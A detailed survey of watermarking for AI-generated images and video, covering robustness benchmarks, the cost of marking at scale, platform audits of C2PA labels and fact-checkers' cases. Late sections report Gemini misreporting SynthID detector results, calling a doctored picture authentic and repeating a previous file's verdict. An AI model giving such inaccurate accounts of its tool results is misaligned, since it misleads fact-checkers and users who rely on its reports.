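All seven configurations, including ChunkySeal, passed the expected-payload test on all six clips at CRF 23. Even the best configuration failed to read an unknown identifier from 6 of the 48 copies.

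Kazempourradi and colleagues call their video results descriptive and do not claim a significant difference between the watermarks. With six clips, they had little chance of finding one. Their paired test cannot give a p-value below 2/2⁶ (about 0.03) even if one watermark does better on every clip, and correcting for several comparisons raises that minimum. The six unmarked clips produced no false alarms, but the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 46%, so the low false-positive rates for video depend entirely on the coin-toss formula.

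In a separate experiment with more material from the same study, the researchers marked 120 five-second clips, mostly from open-licence films, with VideoSeal and put them through 24 alterations, including heavier compression (H.264 at CRF 35), crops, flips, a five-degree rotation and a quarter turn. VideoSeal passed the expected-payload test on 92% of the copies. It withstood the crops, flips and rotations, as well as the insertion of a 2.5-second excerpt into five seconds of another clip, which leaves half of the frames unmarked. It failed when the clip was shrunk to half size and placed over another video.

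None of the unmarked clips matched a registered payload. Adding a fingerprint search recovered almost no additional clips, unlike with images, where the two methods tended to fail on different copies. The 92% figure is only for confirming a known payload, since the detector rarely read all 256 bits after compression.

Watermarks could in principle survive differently in generated video than in camera footage. VideoMarkBench, a 2025 benchmark, tests four video watermarks against 12 alterations on clips from three video generators instead of camera footage. In the PixelSeal comparison above, which included both kinds, the scores for generated and camera clips differed by at most six percentage points, and usually by one to four, which is far less than the differences between edits.

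### The same file on two processors

Detection also depends slightly on the computer that runs it. Kazempourradi and colleagues decoded twelve compressed clips marked with VideoSeal on both an x86 Linux server and an ARM-based Apple laptop. For two of the twelve, the results differed in one or two of the 256 bits. Both clips carried the mark at strength 1.1, where some bits were already borderline for the detector.

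The researchers traced the cause by comparing the machines step by step. The decompressed frames were identical, byte for byte. Converting their brightness and colour channels back into red, green and blue gave slightly different values on each machine, although both used the same version of the same software library. To rule out other causes, the researchers saved the converted frames from each machine and ran the detector on both sets on both machines. The two machines' detector outputs agreed to within 0.00003 when the frames were the same. Swapping in the other machine's frames changed the outputs by up to 0.92 and flipped up to two bits.

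Two bits in 256 hardly matter to a test that tolerates 89 errors, but they do matter when a service uses the payload to look up a stored C2PA manifest without error correction. The lookup could then succeed on one computer and fail on another. The researchers recommend a fixed, portable colour conversion, or a detector that works directly on the brightness and colour channels.

### What it costs to mark video at scale

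In a laboratory test, VideoSeal 0.0 took 0.42 seconds to mark one second of video on a graphics processor (GPU) and 1.14 seconds on ordinary processors (CPUs). Detection took 0.11 seconds on the GPU and 0.69 seconds on CPUs. These times exclude loading and saving the file. In the October 2026 benchmark, PixelSeal marked about 31 frames of 1080p video per second on one GPU, at a cost of roughly $0.97 in rented computing per hour of video.

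Laboratory tests leave out some practical demands on platforms that handle uploads, which Meta described in an engineering account in November 2025. Meta watermarks videos to detect AI-generated ones, establish who posted a video first, and identify the tool or camera that made it.

Meta's engineers found CPUs cheaper to operate than GPUs for watermarking video, although they had expected GPUs to be the natural choice. The available GPUs had no video encoder, so every full-size frame had to go to the GPU for marking and back to the CPU for compression, which left the GPUs idle much of the time. Running everything on CPUs at first took more than twice as long. After the engineers tuned how the program divided work among processor threads and sampled frames, a single job took within 5% of the GPU time. CPUs were cheaper because they could also run many jobs at once without slowing down.

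Watermarking can also raise a video's bitrate, the amount of data per second. The codec cannot predict the watermark's detail, so the encoder must either use extra data to store it or round it away. Meta's first version needed about 20% more data for the same quality. The engineers reduced the increase by choosing which frames to mark. Meta calls the remaining increase minimal and says detection accuracy hardly suffered, but publishes no figure for either.

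Picture quality was hard to measure. Early versions scored well on VMAF and SSIM, another standard quality measure, but people could still see the mark. The engineers added a processing step and adjusted the settings based on inspections by many people. Fernandez and colleagues had found the same problem with VideoSeal 0.0, whose marks could annoy viewers in some videos even when the scores were very high. The VMAF scores in the benchmark table are therefore only a rough ranking of the watermarks, and a platform would also need to show marked clips to people before choosing a strength.

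## Laboratory tests on edited pictures: does the score show how much was changed?

Amazon says the score from its Nova detector indicates how much someone has edited a picture. This makes sense because when an AI tool replaces part of a marked picture, the new pixels carry no mark, so the detector has less signal to find.

For the classical detector, which averages signed coefficients, replacing a share f of the picture lowers the expected average from α to (1 − f)α, so replacing half the picture halves the average. Bit accuracy does not fall in proportion. If the embedder spreads every bit over the whole picture, and the mark starts out five times as strong as the picture's own contribution to the average, as in the earlier example, the detector reads a bit correctly with probability Φ(5(1 − f)), where Φ(z) is the chance that a normally distributed number falls below z.

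| Share of the picture replaced | Average, as a share of its original value | Bit accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.000 |
| 30% | 0.7 | 1.000 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.994 |
| 70% | 0.3 | 0.933 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.691 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.500 |

Bit accuracy hardly changes until more than half the picture has been replaced. Repeating each bit over a wide area makes the payload durable, but it also hides how much was replaced. WAM's score follows the replaced area more closely because it is the share of pixels that the detector classifies as marked.

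### Losing the mark but keeping the content

This calculation covers only replacement, but other changes lower the score too. Sander and colleagues applied four kinds of change to 10,000 everyday photographs and measured how many payload bits survived in six watermarks. The pixel-value changes included JPEG compression, blur and shifts of hue, contrast and brightness. The geometric changes were flips, crops, rotations and perspective changes. For inpainting, an AI tool filled in about 30% of the picture. For splicing, they pasted 10% of the marked picture onto an unmarked background.

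| Watermark | Value changes | Geometric changes | Inpainting, about 30% replaced | Splicing, 90% unmarked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DWT-DCT | 58.1% | 50.5% | 81.7% | 59.9% |
| HiDDeN | 87.2% | 80.1% | 88.7% | 68.0% |
| TrustMark | 98.2% | 71.4% | 83.2% | 57.1% |
| WAM | 99.9% | 91.8% | 99.2% | 95.3% |

All six watermarks, including the two not shown, lost more bits to the geometric changes than to inpainting. Crops remove content, but flips and rotations leave the scene intact. If TrustMark's bit accuracy were used to measure editing, a typical rotated or cropped photograph would rank as more heavily edited than one with nearly a third of its contents replaced, and a strong colour shift would barely lower the score.

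WAM's bit accuracy doesn't show how much of a picture was changed. It stays at 95.3% when 90% of the picture is unmarked, because the detector reads the message only from pixels that it rates as marked.

### W-Bench: eleven watermarks under AI editing

Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Watermarking Using Generative Priors Against Image Editing*, tested AI editing more widely. Their benchmark, W-Bench, covers eleven watermarks and four kinds of editing on photographs of 512 × 512 pixels:

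- **Regeneration.** The program adds noise to the picture and a diffusion model removes it again. The result looks much like the original, although heavier noise brings in invented details.
- **Global editing.** A model such as InstructPix2Pix follows a written instruction and redraws the whole picture.
- **Local editing.** The user also supplies a mask, and everything outside it stays the same. The masks covered 10% to 60% of the picture.
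- **Image-to-video generation.** Stable Video Diffusion turns the picture into a clip, and the detector checks its frames.

The table gives the share of watermarked pictures that each detector found at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, averaged over several levels of difficulty. The editor UltraEdit appears twice because it works with or without a mask. The last two rows are versions of VINE, the watermark that Lu and colleagues built in response to the results.

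| Watermark | PSNR (dB) | Regeneration | InstructPix2Pix | UltraEdit, whole picture | UltraEdit, masked | Video frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBRS | 27.4 | 100% | 84% | 8% | 100% | 14% |
| StegaStamp | 29.7 | 91% | 94% | 51% | 99% | 31% |
| SepMark | 35.5 | 61% | 88% | 52% | 93% | 9% |
| PIMoG | 37.7 | 83% | 73% | 40% | 74% | 14% |
| TrustMark | 41.3 | 9% | 78% | 43% | 77% | 40% |
| CIN | 43.2 | 45% | 51% | 17% | 51% | 3% |
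| SSL | 41.8 | 2% | 25% | 11% | 25% | 4% |
| RivaGAN | 40.4 | 10% | 6% | 4% | 34% | 3% |
| DWT-DCT-SVD | 40.4 | 3% | 4% | 4% | 25% | 1% |
| EditGuard | 37.6 | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| DWT-DCT | 40.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| VINE-B | 40.5 | 91% | 96% | 81% | 100% | 25% |
| VINE-R | 37.3 | 100% | 97% | 87% | 100% | 36% |

The two UltraEdit columns are the best evidence that the extent of an edit affects whether a watermark survives. Except for those detected rarely or never, every watermark survived more often when a mask protected part of the picture.

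In the rest of the table, watermark survival varies widely with the kind of edit. Regeneration, which is meant to change nothing a viewer would notice, left TrustMark readable in 9% of pictures. A global UltraEdit edit left it readable in 43%, and replacing up to 60% of the picture with a masked edit left it readable in 77%. MBRS survived regeneration almost every time but survived a global UltraEdit edit in only 8% of pictures. Regeneration therefore did more damage than a global UltraEdit edit to TrustMark but less to MBRS, so no general rule can convert a loss of signal into an amount of editing.

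Lu and colleagues traced much of the difference to frequency. They added a faint ring pattern to the broad shapes, middle detail or fine detail of 1,000 pictures, then checked which patterns remained after editing. The editors mostly removed the patterns in middle and fine detail and left the ones in broad shapes. Lu and colleagues infer that image generators concentrate on the layout and content that a text prompt describes, and smooth out the rest. A mark in fine detail can therefore disappear even if the scene stays the same.

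Blurring has a similar effect on the frequencies and takes much less computation during training than a diffusion model. Adding several kinds of blur to the training of a simple network raised detection after a global UltraEdit edit from 33% to 62%, but lowered PSNR by 2.4 dB. To recover picture quality, the team replaced the simple embedder with SDXL-Turbo, a one-step image generator, which gave VINE-B. They then trained it further with InstructPix2Pix in the loop to get VINE-R, whose watermark is more robust but slightly more visible.

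Nearly every mark failed to survive video generation, probably because moving objects and cameras change the layout. But the generator matters too. With a different model, MAGE+, and different starting pictures, detection in the first ten frames was 89% for TrustMark and 91% for VINE-R.

### A newer editor

The editors in W-Bench date from 2024 or earlier. In *Are Watermarked Images Editable?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested FLUX.1 Kontext, a 2025 model with 12 billion parameters that edits pictures according to written instructions. They used VINE, TrustMark and SleeperMark, which marks pictures during generation, and set the detection threshold for a 1% false-positive rate. The table gives the share of edited pictures in which the detector still found the mark, with average bit accuracy in brackets.

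| Watermark | Bedrooms | Churches | Everyday photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| VINE | 23.9% (0.60) | 42.2% (0.69) | 65.0% (0.81) |
| TrustMark | 16.1% (0.58) | 41.7% (0.66) | 60.6% (0.76) |
| SleeperMark | 17.8% (0.57) | 33.9% (0.66) | 75.0% (0.84) |

VINE did far worse here than in W-Bench, even though the threshold was ten times more lenient, so its resistance to the older editors did not carry over. Survival rates can differ greatly between editors. SleeperMark survived in 99.9% of church pictures edited with DiffusionCLIP, an older tool, but in 33.9% of those edited with FLUX.1 Kontext.

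The differences between columns offer some support for a link between the score and how much was changed. For bedrooms and churches, the instructions changed the type of scene, for example to a gothic cathedral. More of the mark survived in everyday photographs, where the instructions included lighting changes and small additions such as a butterfly. But the everyday photographs were also twice as wide and twice as high, which could explain part of the gap, and each set had only 30 test pictures.

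Wu and colleagues then tried to recover the lost marks by retraining the detectors on up to 3,200 edited pictures. On new bedroom pictures, the retrained detectors found 15.0% to 23.3% of the marks, within five percentage points of the originals. Using eight times as much training data made no difference. They explain this with a result from information theory. If an edited picture keeps I bits of information about a message of B random bits, any detector will get the complete message wrong with a probability of at least

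1 − (I + 1)/B

If 20 bits of information remain from a 100-bit message, even a perfect detector fails at least 79% of the time. The experiment suggests that a simple fix is unlikely, but it does not prove that so little information remained, because a different kind of detector might do better.

A heavily edited picture can score almost the same as one that never had a watermark, so a score near 0.5 does not distinguish between them.

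Wu and colleagues also retrained the editor itself to keep the mark, with a system called SafeMark. They train small added components that work only in the last 6 of the editor's 28 steps, when the layout is already fixed. The training loss has two parts:

L = λ_sem · |x_ref − x_edit| + λ_wm · max(0, τ − A)

The first part keeps the new edit x_edit close to x_ref, the edit that the original model would have made. The second penalises a smoothed form of the bit accuracy A when it falls below a target τ. Detection rose to between 97.8% and 100%, and bit accuracy to between 0.92 and 0.99. At most 1.1% of unmarked pictures came out with a detectable mark, so the editor was not simply adding one to every picture. It also preserved messages that had not appeared in its training.

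SafeMark makes the score a worse measure of editing. After SafeMark has turned a church into a different building, the score is still close to 1. If any watermark survived every edit, as its designers intend, its score would never fall and so couldn't show how much a picture had been changed.

### What a graded answer adds

In a small test of PixelSeal, Nemecek and colleagues used JPEG compression and random noise with a tenth of the picture's signal power, neither of which changes the picture's content. The earlier noisy copy with 157 matching bits came from this test. The researchers also added noise to five video clips, made from the same five descriptions as the pictures and watermarked with VideoSeal. The table gives bit accuracy, and the threshold for "found" was 0.578.

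| Scene | Picture, JPEG | Picture, noise | Video clip, noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storm | 1.00 | 0.734 | 0.664 |
| Coffee machine | 0.969 | 0.613 | 0.504 |
| Office desk | 0.965 | 0.652 | 0.727 |
| Server room | 0.988 | 0.738 | 0.910 |
| Person walking | 0.996 | 0.684 | 0.703 |

A yes-or-no detector would report the watermark as found in all ten altered pictures, while a graded one would show that JPEG compression hardly affected it and noise removed much of it.

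The score is not a reliable measure of how much a picture was edited, however. Every picture received the same amount of noise, yet scores ranged from 0.613 to 0.738 for the pictures and from 0.504 to 0.910 for the clips. The content of the picture evidently affects how much of the mark survives. Three of the five noisy pictures also scored between 0.57 and 0.69, the range of average scores after FLUX.1 Kontext changed the type of scene in bedroom and church pictures. The comparison is rough because the watermarks differ, but a score of 0.65 alone would not show whether a picture had only gained noise or had its scene changed.

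Detectors also differ in the scores they give unmarked pictures. Lu and colleagues found that SSL, one of the watermarks in W-Bench, often had a bit accuracy above 0.7 on unmarked pictures. In their example of two 100-bit watermarks, the detector for the first reads 80% of bits correctly from marked pictures and 50% from unmarked ones, while the detector for the second reads 90% and 70%. At the same very low false-positive rate, the first detector finds 99% of marked pictures and the second only 80%, despite its higher bit accuracy.

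Gowal and colleagues also suggest that, for detectors that read a payload, the number of payloads in use that are compatible with the returned bits is often a good indicator of tampering. A clean copy should fit only one payload, while a damaged copy leaves more bits in doubt and may fit several. However, the number would rise with any damage to the bits, whether from noise or from a replaced face.

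### Finding which part carries the mark

A single score adds up evidence of the watermark from the whole picture without recording where it was found. Two edited copies can both score 0.9 on WAM's scale even if one has a new face and the other has a new patch of sky. A map of the marked pixels shows where the mark is missing, so a viewer can look at what is there.

WAM produces such a map because its designers treated detection as segmentation, which means assigning every pixel to a category. For each pixel, the detector returns 33 numbers, one for whether the pixel carries the mark and one for each of the 32 payload bits. During training, the program pastes marked regions of many shapes into unmarked pictures, and the detector learns to outline them.

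In tests by Sander and colleagues, the detector recovered about 31 of the watermark's 32 bits on average when only 10% of a 256 × 256 pixel picture was marked. It recovered about 25 after they cropped the picture to a quarter of its area and enlarged the crop. An unmarked picture would match at least 25 bits by chance about once in 950 times.

A picture can also contain several messages, for example when someone combines the output of two AI tools. The program groups pixels whose readings differ by at most one bit and ignores any group smaller than 1,000 pixels. Sander and colleagues put five messages into separate areas, each covering a tenth of the picture. After a horizontal flip and a contrast change, the detector still read over 95% of the 160 bits correctly. Its outlines also matched the true areas well, with an overlap score of 85% (the shared area divided by the total area the two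 outlines cover). When JPEG compression followed the same two changes, the method failed, which is a serious limit for reposted pictures.

The detector can also miss small replacements. When the mark covered 95% of the picture, the detector tended to rate every pixel as marked. The marked area was a centred rectangle in a 512 × 512 pixel picture, so the unmarked 5% was a frame only about six pixels wide. A compact patch of the same area might be easier to find. In examples with inpainting, the detector's map did show some of the replaced parts as unmarked.

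EditGuard adds a fragile mark, which breaks wherever someone alters the picture, and a sturdier one that carries the payload. It is hard to make the fragile mark survive harmless changes but break under harmful ones. EditGuard's map of the altered areas failed after cropping, and in W-Bench the detector found the payload in at most 6% of AI-edited pictures.

The most direct way to measure how much someone changed a picture is to compare the copy with the original, if someone kept it. A surviving watermark can help by leading to a stored manifest or source file. Software can then match distinctive points in the two pictures, line them up and compare them. Kazempourradi and colleagues describe this matching as the standard way to confirm a partial copy. They also mention an Adobe tool that finds edited regions, though its code is not public.

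### A real photograph with a small AI retouch

In all these tests, the picture is edited after it is marked, whereas with AI retouching the mark is added after the edit. Suppose a photographer uses an AI tool to remove a lamp post from a real photograph, and the provider marks the finished file. A post-hoc embedder such as SynthID's adds its pattern to the whole picture, so the detector finds a strong signal everywhere, as it would in a fully AI-generated picture. WAM's map would show the whole photograph as marked.

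The marked file is x + αw in both cases. The pattern w may depend on what the picture looks like, but not on how much of it came from a camera. The score can therefore reflect only changes made after the watermark was embedded, so under Amazon's interpretation this photograph would count as barely edited. A better detector cannot fix this, because the pixels do not contain information about how much of the picture came from a camera.

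Marking the whole file can be reasonable. Lu and colleagues note that editing tools that work without a mask often change the background unasked, even if it looks the same. A photograph that seems lightly retouched may therefore consist entirely of pixels that a model generated. A masked edit replaces only the pixels inside the mask and keeps the camera's pixels everywhere else.

When an edit replaces only part of a picture, a provider could watermark just that part, and a detector like WAM's could outline it. The user would still have to decide how large the marked area must be for the picture to count as watermarked. In their comparison with other watermarks, Sander and colleagues counted a picture if the detector flagged more than 7% of its pixels. At that threshold, a retouch covering 3% of a photograph would go unreported, but it would be reported if someone cropped the picture closely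 around it.

The provider could also record in the payload whether a picture was generated or is an edited photograph. SynthID-O's 136 bits leave room for that, but heavy editing can damage those bits, and the detector would have to show them to the user. A C2PA manifest can hold the same information, as Nova Canvas's does, until a platform strips it. Google's public detector gives one answer for both files that AI made and files that AI edited, so a photographer who removed a lamp post gets the same result as someone who generated the whole street.

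## Marks in use: platform audits and fact-checkers' cases

Researchers choose the edits in laboratory tests, but social media companies process uploads with their own software and rarely disclose how. Journalists have investigated this by posting AI-generated files they had made and recording what happened to the marks and labels.

### One Sora video on eight platforms

For *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), Washington Post reporters generated a video with Sora, OpenAI's video app. They confirmed that its C2PA manifest listed OpenAI as the issuer and labeled the clip as AI-generated. They then posted the file on eight major platforms with the default posting settings.

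All eight platforms stripped the manifest. Only YouTube showed any notice that the clip wasn't real, and viewers had to open the video's description to find it. The notice read "Altered or synthetic content" and did not mention AI.

YouTube's result shows that a platform can strip a video's manifest and still label the video. It can read the manifest on upload, store the information, and then give viewers a new file without the manifest. YouTube probably did this, since the reporters had used the default settings.

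One clip is a small sample, but it is better evidence about metadata stripping than about watermark survival, because a platform usually runs similar uploads through the same software. A second Sora clip posted in the same way would very likely have lost its manifest too. The result is weaker evidence about photographs, which the platform may process differently. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that most of the original metadata was still disappearing in September 2026.

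The reporters could not test Sora's watermark because OpenAI kept the detector for internal use. OpenAI told users that it could detect its invisible markers "with high accuracy". Videos made with the version of Sora for software developers had neither Content Credentials nor the visible logo from the start.

Google replied that Content Credentials are one part of its approach and that adoption will take time. Meta, OpenAI, TikTok, Snapchat and X did not respond.

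### Indicator's two audits

Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, tested how platforms label AI content on a larger scale in October 2025. Over three weeks it published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55%. TikTok labelled videos from its own in-app generator but no other AI videos, and Google and Meta regularly missed content from their own tools. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the findings.

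In March 2026 Indicator repeated the audit with more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. Every platform except Instagram labelled a larger share than before. The table combines the audit's results with an analysis by the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC, 2026), which sets technical standards for the news industry.

| Platform | Share labelled, March 2026 | Which generators' content it recognised |
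|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | All of OpenAI's and Google's, none of Meta's |
| Pinterest | 67% | OpenAI's and Meta's, but not Google's |
| YouTube | About 50% | All of OpenAI's, but not Meta's |
| TikTok | About a third | Not Meta's |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) | Some of Meta's |

The pattern follows from where each generator records that AI made the file. OpenAI, Google and Meta AI all use the same IPTC vocabulary, which also supplies the digitalSourceType values in C2PA manifests. OpenAI and Google put the record in a manifest, but they follow different versions of the C2PA specification. Meta AI puts it in the file's ordinary photo metadata and did not seem to attach a manifest, although Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee.

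IPTC infers that LinkedIn reads manifests but not the ordinary metadata field, and that Instagram does the opposite. Pinterest seems to read both, but its software can't interpret the more complex manifests that Google writes. IPTC recommends that every generator write the statement in both the manifest and the metadata field. IPTC has an interest in promoting its own metadata field, but the audit supports the advice. Pinterest recognised Meta's files through that field, while LinkedIn missed them.

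This also explains why LinkedIn and Pinterest tied. If Indicator's test files came in equal numbers from the three companies, a platform that recognised files from two of them would label two-thirds. The 67% therefore depends on the mix of test files as well as on the platform. If nine in ten files had come from Meta, LinkedIn would have labelled only 10%.

Instagram's 14% labelling rate is harder to explain by the mix of images. If a third of the 105 images came from Meta, Instagram labelled fewer than half of its parent company's images. Indicator found that the upload device also affected whether images were labelled, which may account for some of the misses.

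The improvement since October came partly from Google, which had begun to attach C2PA metadata more consistently, and partly from the platforms. LinkedIn and Pinterest showed no notice on the Post's Sora clip in 2025, but by March 2026 both labelled all the OpenAI content in the audit.

### Three ways to lose a label

An audit that records only labels can't show why a label is missing, and there are three common causes even when the generator has marked the file properly.

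| Failure | What a tester can observe | What would fix it |
|---|---|---|
| The platform strips the metadata | The uploaded file has a manifest and the downloaded copy has none | Software that carries the manifest over or writes a new one |
| The platform has the metadata but doesn't show it | No label, and no way to tell from outside whether the platform read the manifest | A visible label |
| The platform doesn't read the watermark | No label, although the provider's detector finds the mark in the downloaded copy | A detector that the platform can run on uploads |

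The Post's test established the first failure by inspecting the file before and after. The second is harder to prove because outsiders can't tell whether a platform ignores C2PA data or uses it only internally. Andy Parsons, who leads content authenticity work at Adobe and helped develop C2PA, told Indicator in October 2025 that many platforms read the data but sometimes keep its use internal.

Indicator's March results contain indirect evidence of the third failure. Google marks its generated images with SynthID, but Pinterest did not recognise Google's content, so Pinterest was evidently not using the watermark to assign labels. The mark may still have been readable. A platform that used SynthID's detector could label such a file even if its C2PA software failed or another site had stripped the manifest.

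Rijsbosch and colleagues could tell these failures apart better than the other auditors, because they also ran the providers' detectors on the downloaded copies.

### Journalists' tests of the detectors

To check a suspicious picture for a mark, a member of the public needs a detector from the company that made the mark. In August 2026 Indicator and WITNESS, a human rights organisation, looked for such detectors at thirteen companies that generate images, video or audio (Indicator, *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*). Seven appeared to have no dedicated public detector, although California's AI Transparency Act had required one since 2 August from generators with at least a million monthly users. Only one company's detector correctly identified every image from that company's generator.

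The investigation's 243 tests are enough to show that misses are common but too few to rank the tools precisely. A detector that recognised all 40 of its test images could still have a true miss rate of up to about 7%.

Smaller tests suggest which edits cause trouble. In July 2026, for eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026), a reporter tried the checking tools of Google and OpenAI:

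| Picture | Google's Gemini | OpenAI's checking tool |
|---|---|---|
| Google image, cropped | Found | – |
| ChatGPT image, original file | Not found | Found |
| ChatGPT image, screenshot | – | Not found |
| Image generated by Gemini | – | Not found |

Two of the "not found" results are weak evidence about the watermark's durability. Both companies used SynthID by then, but each company's tool recognised only its own content, so a picture could carry an intact SynthID mark and still get a negative result. According to Google's help page *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, Gemini's watermark check covers pictures from Google's own models.

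The screenshot result is more revealing because OpenAI's tool accepts either a C2PA manifest or a watermark, and the manifest alone could have been enough to identify the original file. A screenshot has no manifest, so the tool could rely only on the watermark, which it did not find. The reporter had no way to check the watermark separately in the original, so the test does not show whether the screenshot damaged the mark or the mark was too weak from the start.

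Staff at the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, found that Google's detector missed a Google AI picture when they photographed it on a screen. This alters an image much more than a screenshot does, because the camera sees the display at an angle, adds blur and noise, and records the room's light. It combines geometric changes with changes to pixel values, and such combinations were the hardest group for SynthID-O in Google's own laboratory tests.

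In the summer of 2026, Meta opened its own public detector for Content Seal, the watermark it uses on its AI-generated media. According to the EBU, Reuters found in July that the detector failed to identify some of Meta's own pictures after cropping. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that the watermark should withstand common edits but might be lost in a heavy crop. Open watermarks showed the same weakness in laboratory tests. The EBU's account does not include how much cropping Meta considers heavy.

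OpenAI's tool does not accept video, so journalists have tried uploading screenshots of single frames. This is a poor substitute for a video detector, which can combine weak readings from many frames.

Ars Technica's *Google's SynthID watermark is hard to break* (July 2026) was more favourable, though its full title adds that the watermark doesn't solve AI misinformation. SynthID can survive most ordinary handling but still fail when someone photographs the image on a screen, and its durability doesn't help with pictures from generators that never added a mark.

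Maldita.es' *SynthID* (2026), a guide from a Spanish fact-checking organisation, recommends using a reverse image search to find the oldest available version of a picture before uploading it to Google's detector. An early copy has usually been compressed and cropped fewer times, which can improve the chances of detecting a watermark.

### Hoaxes that a watermark exposed

In fact-checkers' cases, unlike in audits, nobody knows at the start whether an image or video is AI-generated. The best-known success involved the US senator Mitch McConnell, who went into hospital on 14 June 2026 and made few public appearances afterwards. A picture that seemed to show him in a hospital bed with medical tubes attached spread on Reddit and X. On 8 July the fact-checking site Snopes found a SynthID watermark in the picture and concluded that it was AI-generated.

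The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* reports that the watermark had survived screenshots across platforms. This supports Google's claim that SynthID can withstand real sharing, but it does not show how much sharing, because nobody recorded how many times people had saved, cropped and reposted the copy that Snopes checked.

Two months later, an image of the British home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, wearing a keffiyeh as a hijab circulated on social media. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact identified it as AI-generated in *AI image of Shabana Mahmood wearing keffiyeh headscarf circulating online* (2026), using a SynthID watermark that pointed to OpenAI's tools. Because companies now share the watermark, checkers can use it to trace a picture to a company other than Google.

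A positive result is stronger evidence for a fact-checker than for the editor of a photo archive, because fact-checkers examine pictures that are already suspicious, so a smaller share of the flags will be false alarms. However, *A fact checker's guide to spotting if something is AI*, from the charity Full Fact, reports Google's explanation that the mark can't show whether AI created a new image or modified an existing one. To tell which, checkers need other evidence, such as an earlier copy of the photograph or an account from someone who was there.

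### Three answers about one White House picture

A checking tool can give a wrong answer because the detector misread the pixels or because the software that presents the result made an error. The second kind of error became important in November 2025, when Google let people check a picture by uploading it to Gemini and asking about it. Gemini has to recognise the request, call the detector, match the result to the right file and put it into words. Any of these steps can go wrong even if the detector is right.

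The Intercept's *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide* (2026) concerns a picture that the White House posted on X on 22 January 2026, showing the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong crying during an arrest. Less than an hour earlier, Kristi Noem, the homeland security secretary, had posted the same scene with Levy Armstrong looking composed. The Intercept's reporters gave Gemini the White House picture as saved from X, a cropped and re-encoded copy, and Noem's version, and asked whether SynthID showed that Google's AI had generated the picture.

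Gemini gave three different answers over the course of the day:

1. It replied that, according to SynthID, Google's AI had probably generated or modified all or part of the first two files. It described Noem's version as apparently the original.
2. A few hours later, it called the White House picture "an authentic photograph". It did not mention SynthID, although the reporters had asked for the tool by name. It also described Levy Armstrong as looking stoic, which fits Noem's picture and not the one in question.
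3. Less than an hour after that, it replied that an analysis using SynthID showed the image was not made with Google AI, and that the tool could not tell whether another company's AI was involved.

The Intercept had already published a story based on the first answer. Google could not reproduce that result and asked for the files and the exact wording of the question. The reporters sent the files but had not kept the wording. After several exchanges, a Google spokesperson told them, "Sorry, don't have anything for you."

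The second answer is clearly a chatbot error. The White House did not dispute that the picture was doctored, and nothing in the reply indicated that Gemini had used the detector. A watermark detector also cannot establish that a photograph is authentic, because it only checks for a watermark.

The conflict between the first and third answers is harder to explain. Either the detector wrongly found a mark at first, or it later missed a real one, or Gemini misreported at least one of the results. A detector should return nearly the same score each time it reads the same file, even on different processors, so its answer should change only if the score is very close to the threshold. A fault in Gemini's handling is therefore somewhat more likely, but not certain, since Google may also have changed the detector or its settings during the day.

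The doctored picture also doesn't show which answer was right. Someone could have altered it with another company's AI, which would make the first answer wrong, or with Google's, which would make the third wrong. A standalone detector would have let the reporters test detection separately from the rest of the system, but at the time Google offered that tool only to selected testers.

### A result from the wrong file

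Lead Stories, a US fact-checking site, isolated an error of this kind in the summer of 2026, after its staff got contradictory answers from Gemini in different chats while checking a video. *Warning*, by Maarten Schenk, a co-founder of the site, describes the experiment that followed. Schenk took a photograph and recorded a short video with a camera, then used Gemini to make a matching AI picture and AI video, so he knew the right answer for each of the four files in advance.

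Schenk opened four separate chats and, in each one, uploaded two files of the same type one after the other, asking each time whether the file had a SynthID watermark:

| Chat | First file | Second file | Gemini's answer about the second file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Real photograph | AI picture | No watermark (wrong) |
| 2 | AI picture | Real photograph | Watermark (wrong) |
| 3 | AI video | Real video | Watermark (wrong) |
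| 4 | Real video | AI video | No watermark (wrong) |

Gemini repeated its first answer every time. Other staff reproduced the effect with different files, even when the first was a picture and the second a video. Each time, Gemini briefly displayed a message that it was contacting a verification tool. Schenk suspected that Gemini mixed up the results after calling the detector.

The experiment gives strong evidence against a watermark fault, because Gemini gave opposite answers for the same kind of file depending on what came before it in the chat. If a careful checker had first uploaded an ordinary photograph to confirm that the tool could return a negative result, Gemini would then have declared every AI picture in that chat unmarked.

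Schenk advised users to start a new chat for each file. On 16 July a Google representative told Lead Stories that the company had fixed the problem worldwide, and the site's tests appeared to confirm it.

This fault does not easily explain The Intercept's case six months earlier, because Gemini's first answer there gave a different result for Noem's photograph than for the other two files. Chatbot integration can evidently fail in more than one way.

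### Five politicians' photographs

Google opened its standalone SynthID site to everyone on 7 October 2026, which let people check for the watermark without a chatbot. Two weeks later, Full Fact (2026) reported that Google's detector had flagged five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them denied it. Google updated the detector after the investigation.

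A false alarm is one possible explanation. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a detector would flag about five of every 5,000 unmarked photographs by chance. At a rate of one in a million, it would flag about five in five million. Five false alarms from a much smaller search would suggest either that the detector's real error rate was higher than intended or that the pictures shared something that triggered it. Dao and colleagues found that such clusters can occur when unmarked pictures of one type resemble each other.

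Alternatively, some of the pictures may really have carried a mark. A politician's staff might have used an AI tool to remove an object or extend the background without telling the person who posted the picture. Google Photos has added SynthID to pictures edited with one of its generative tools since February 2025, according to Google's *We’re bringing SynthID to Reimagine in Magic Editor* (2025). The detector could therefore be right that AI had edited the photograph even if the poster honestly denied that it was AI-generated.

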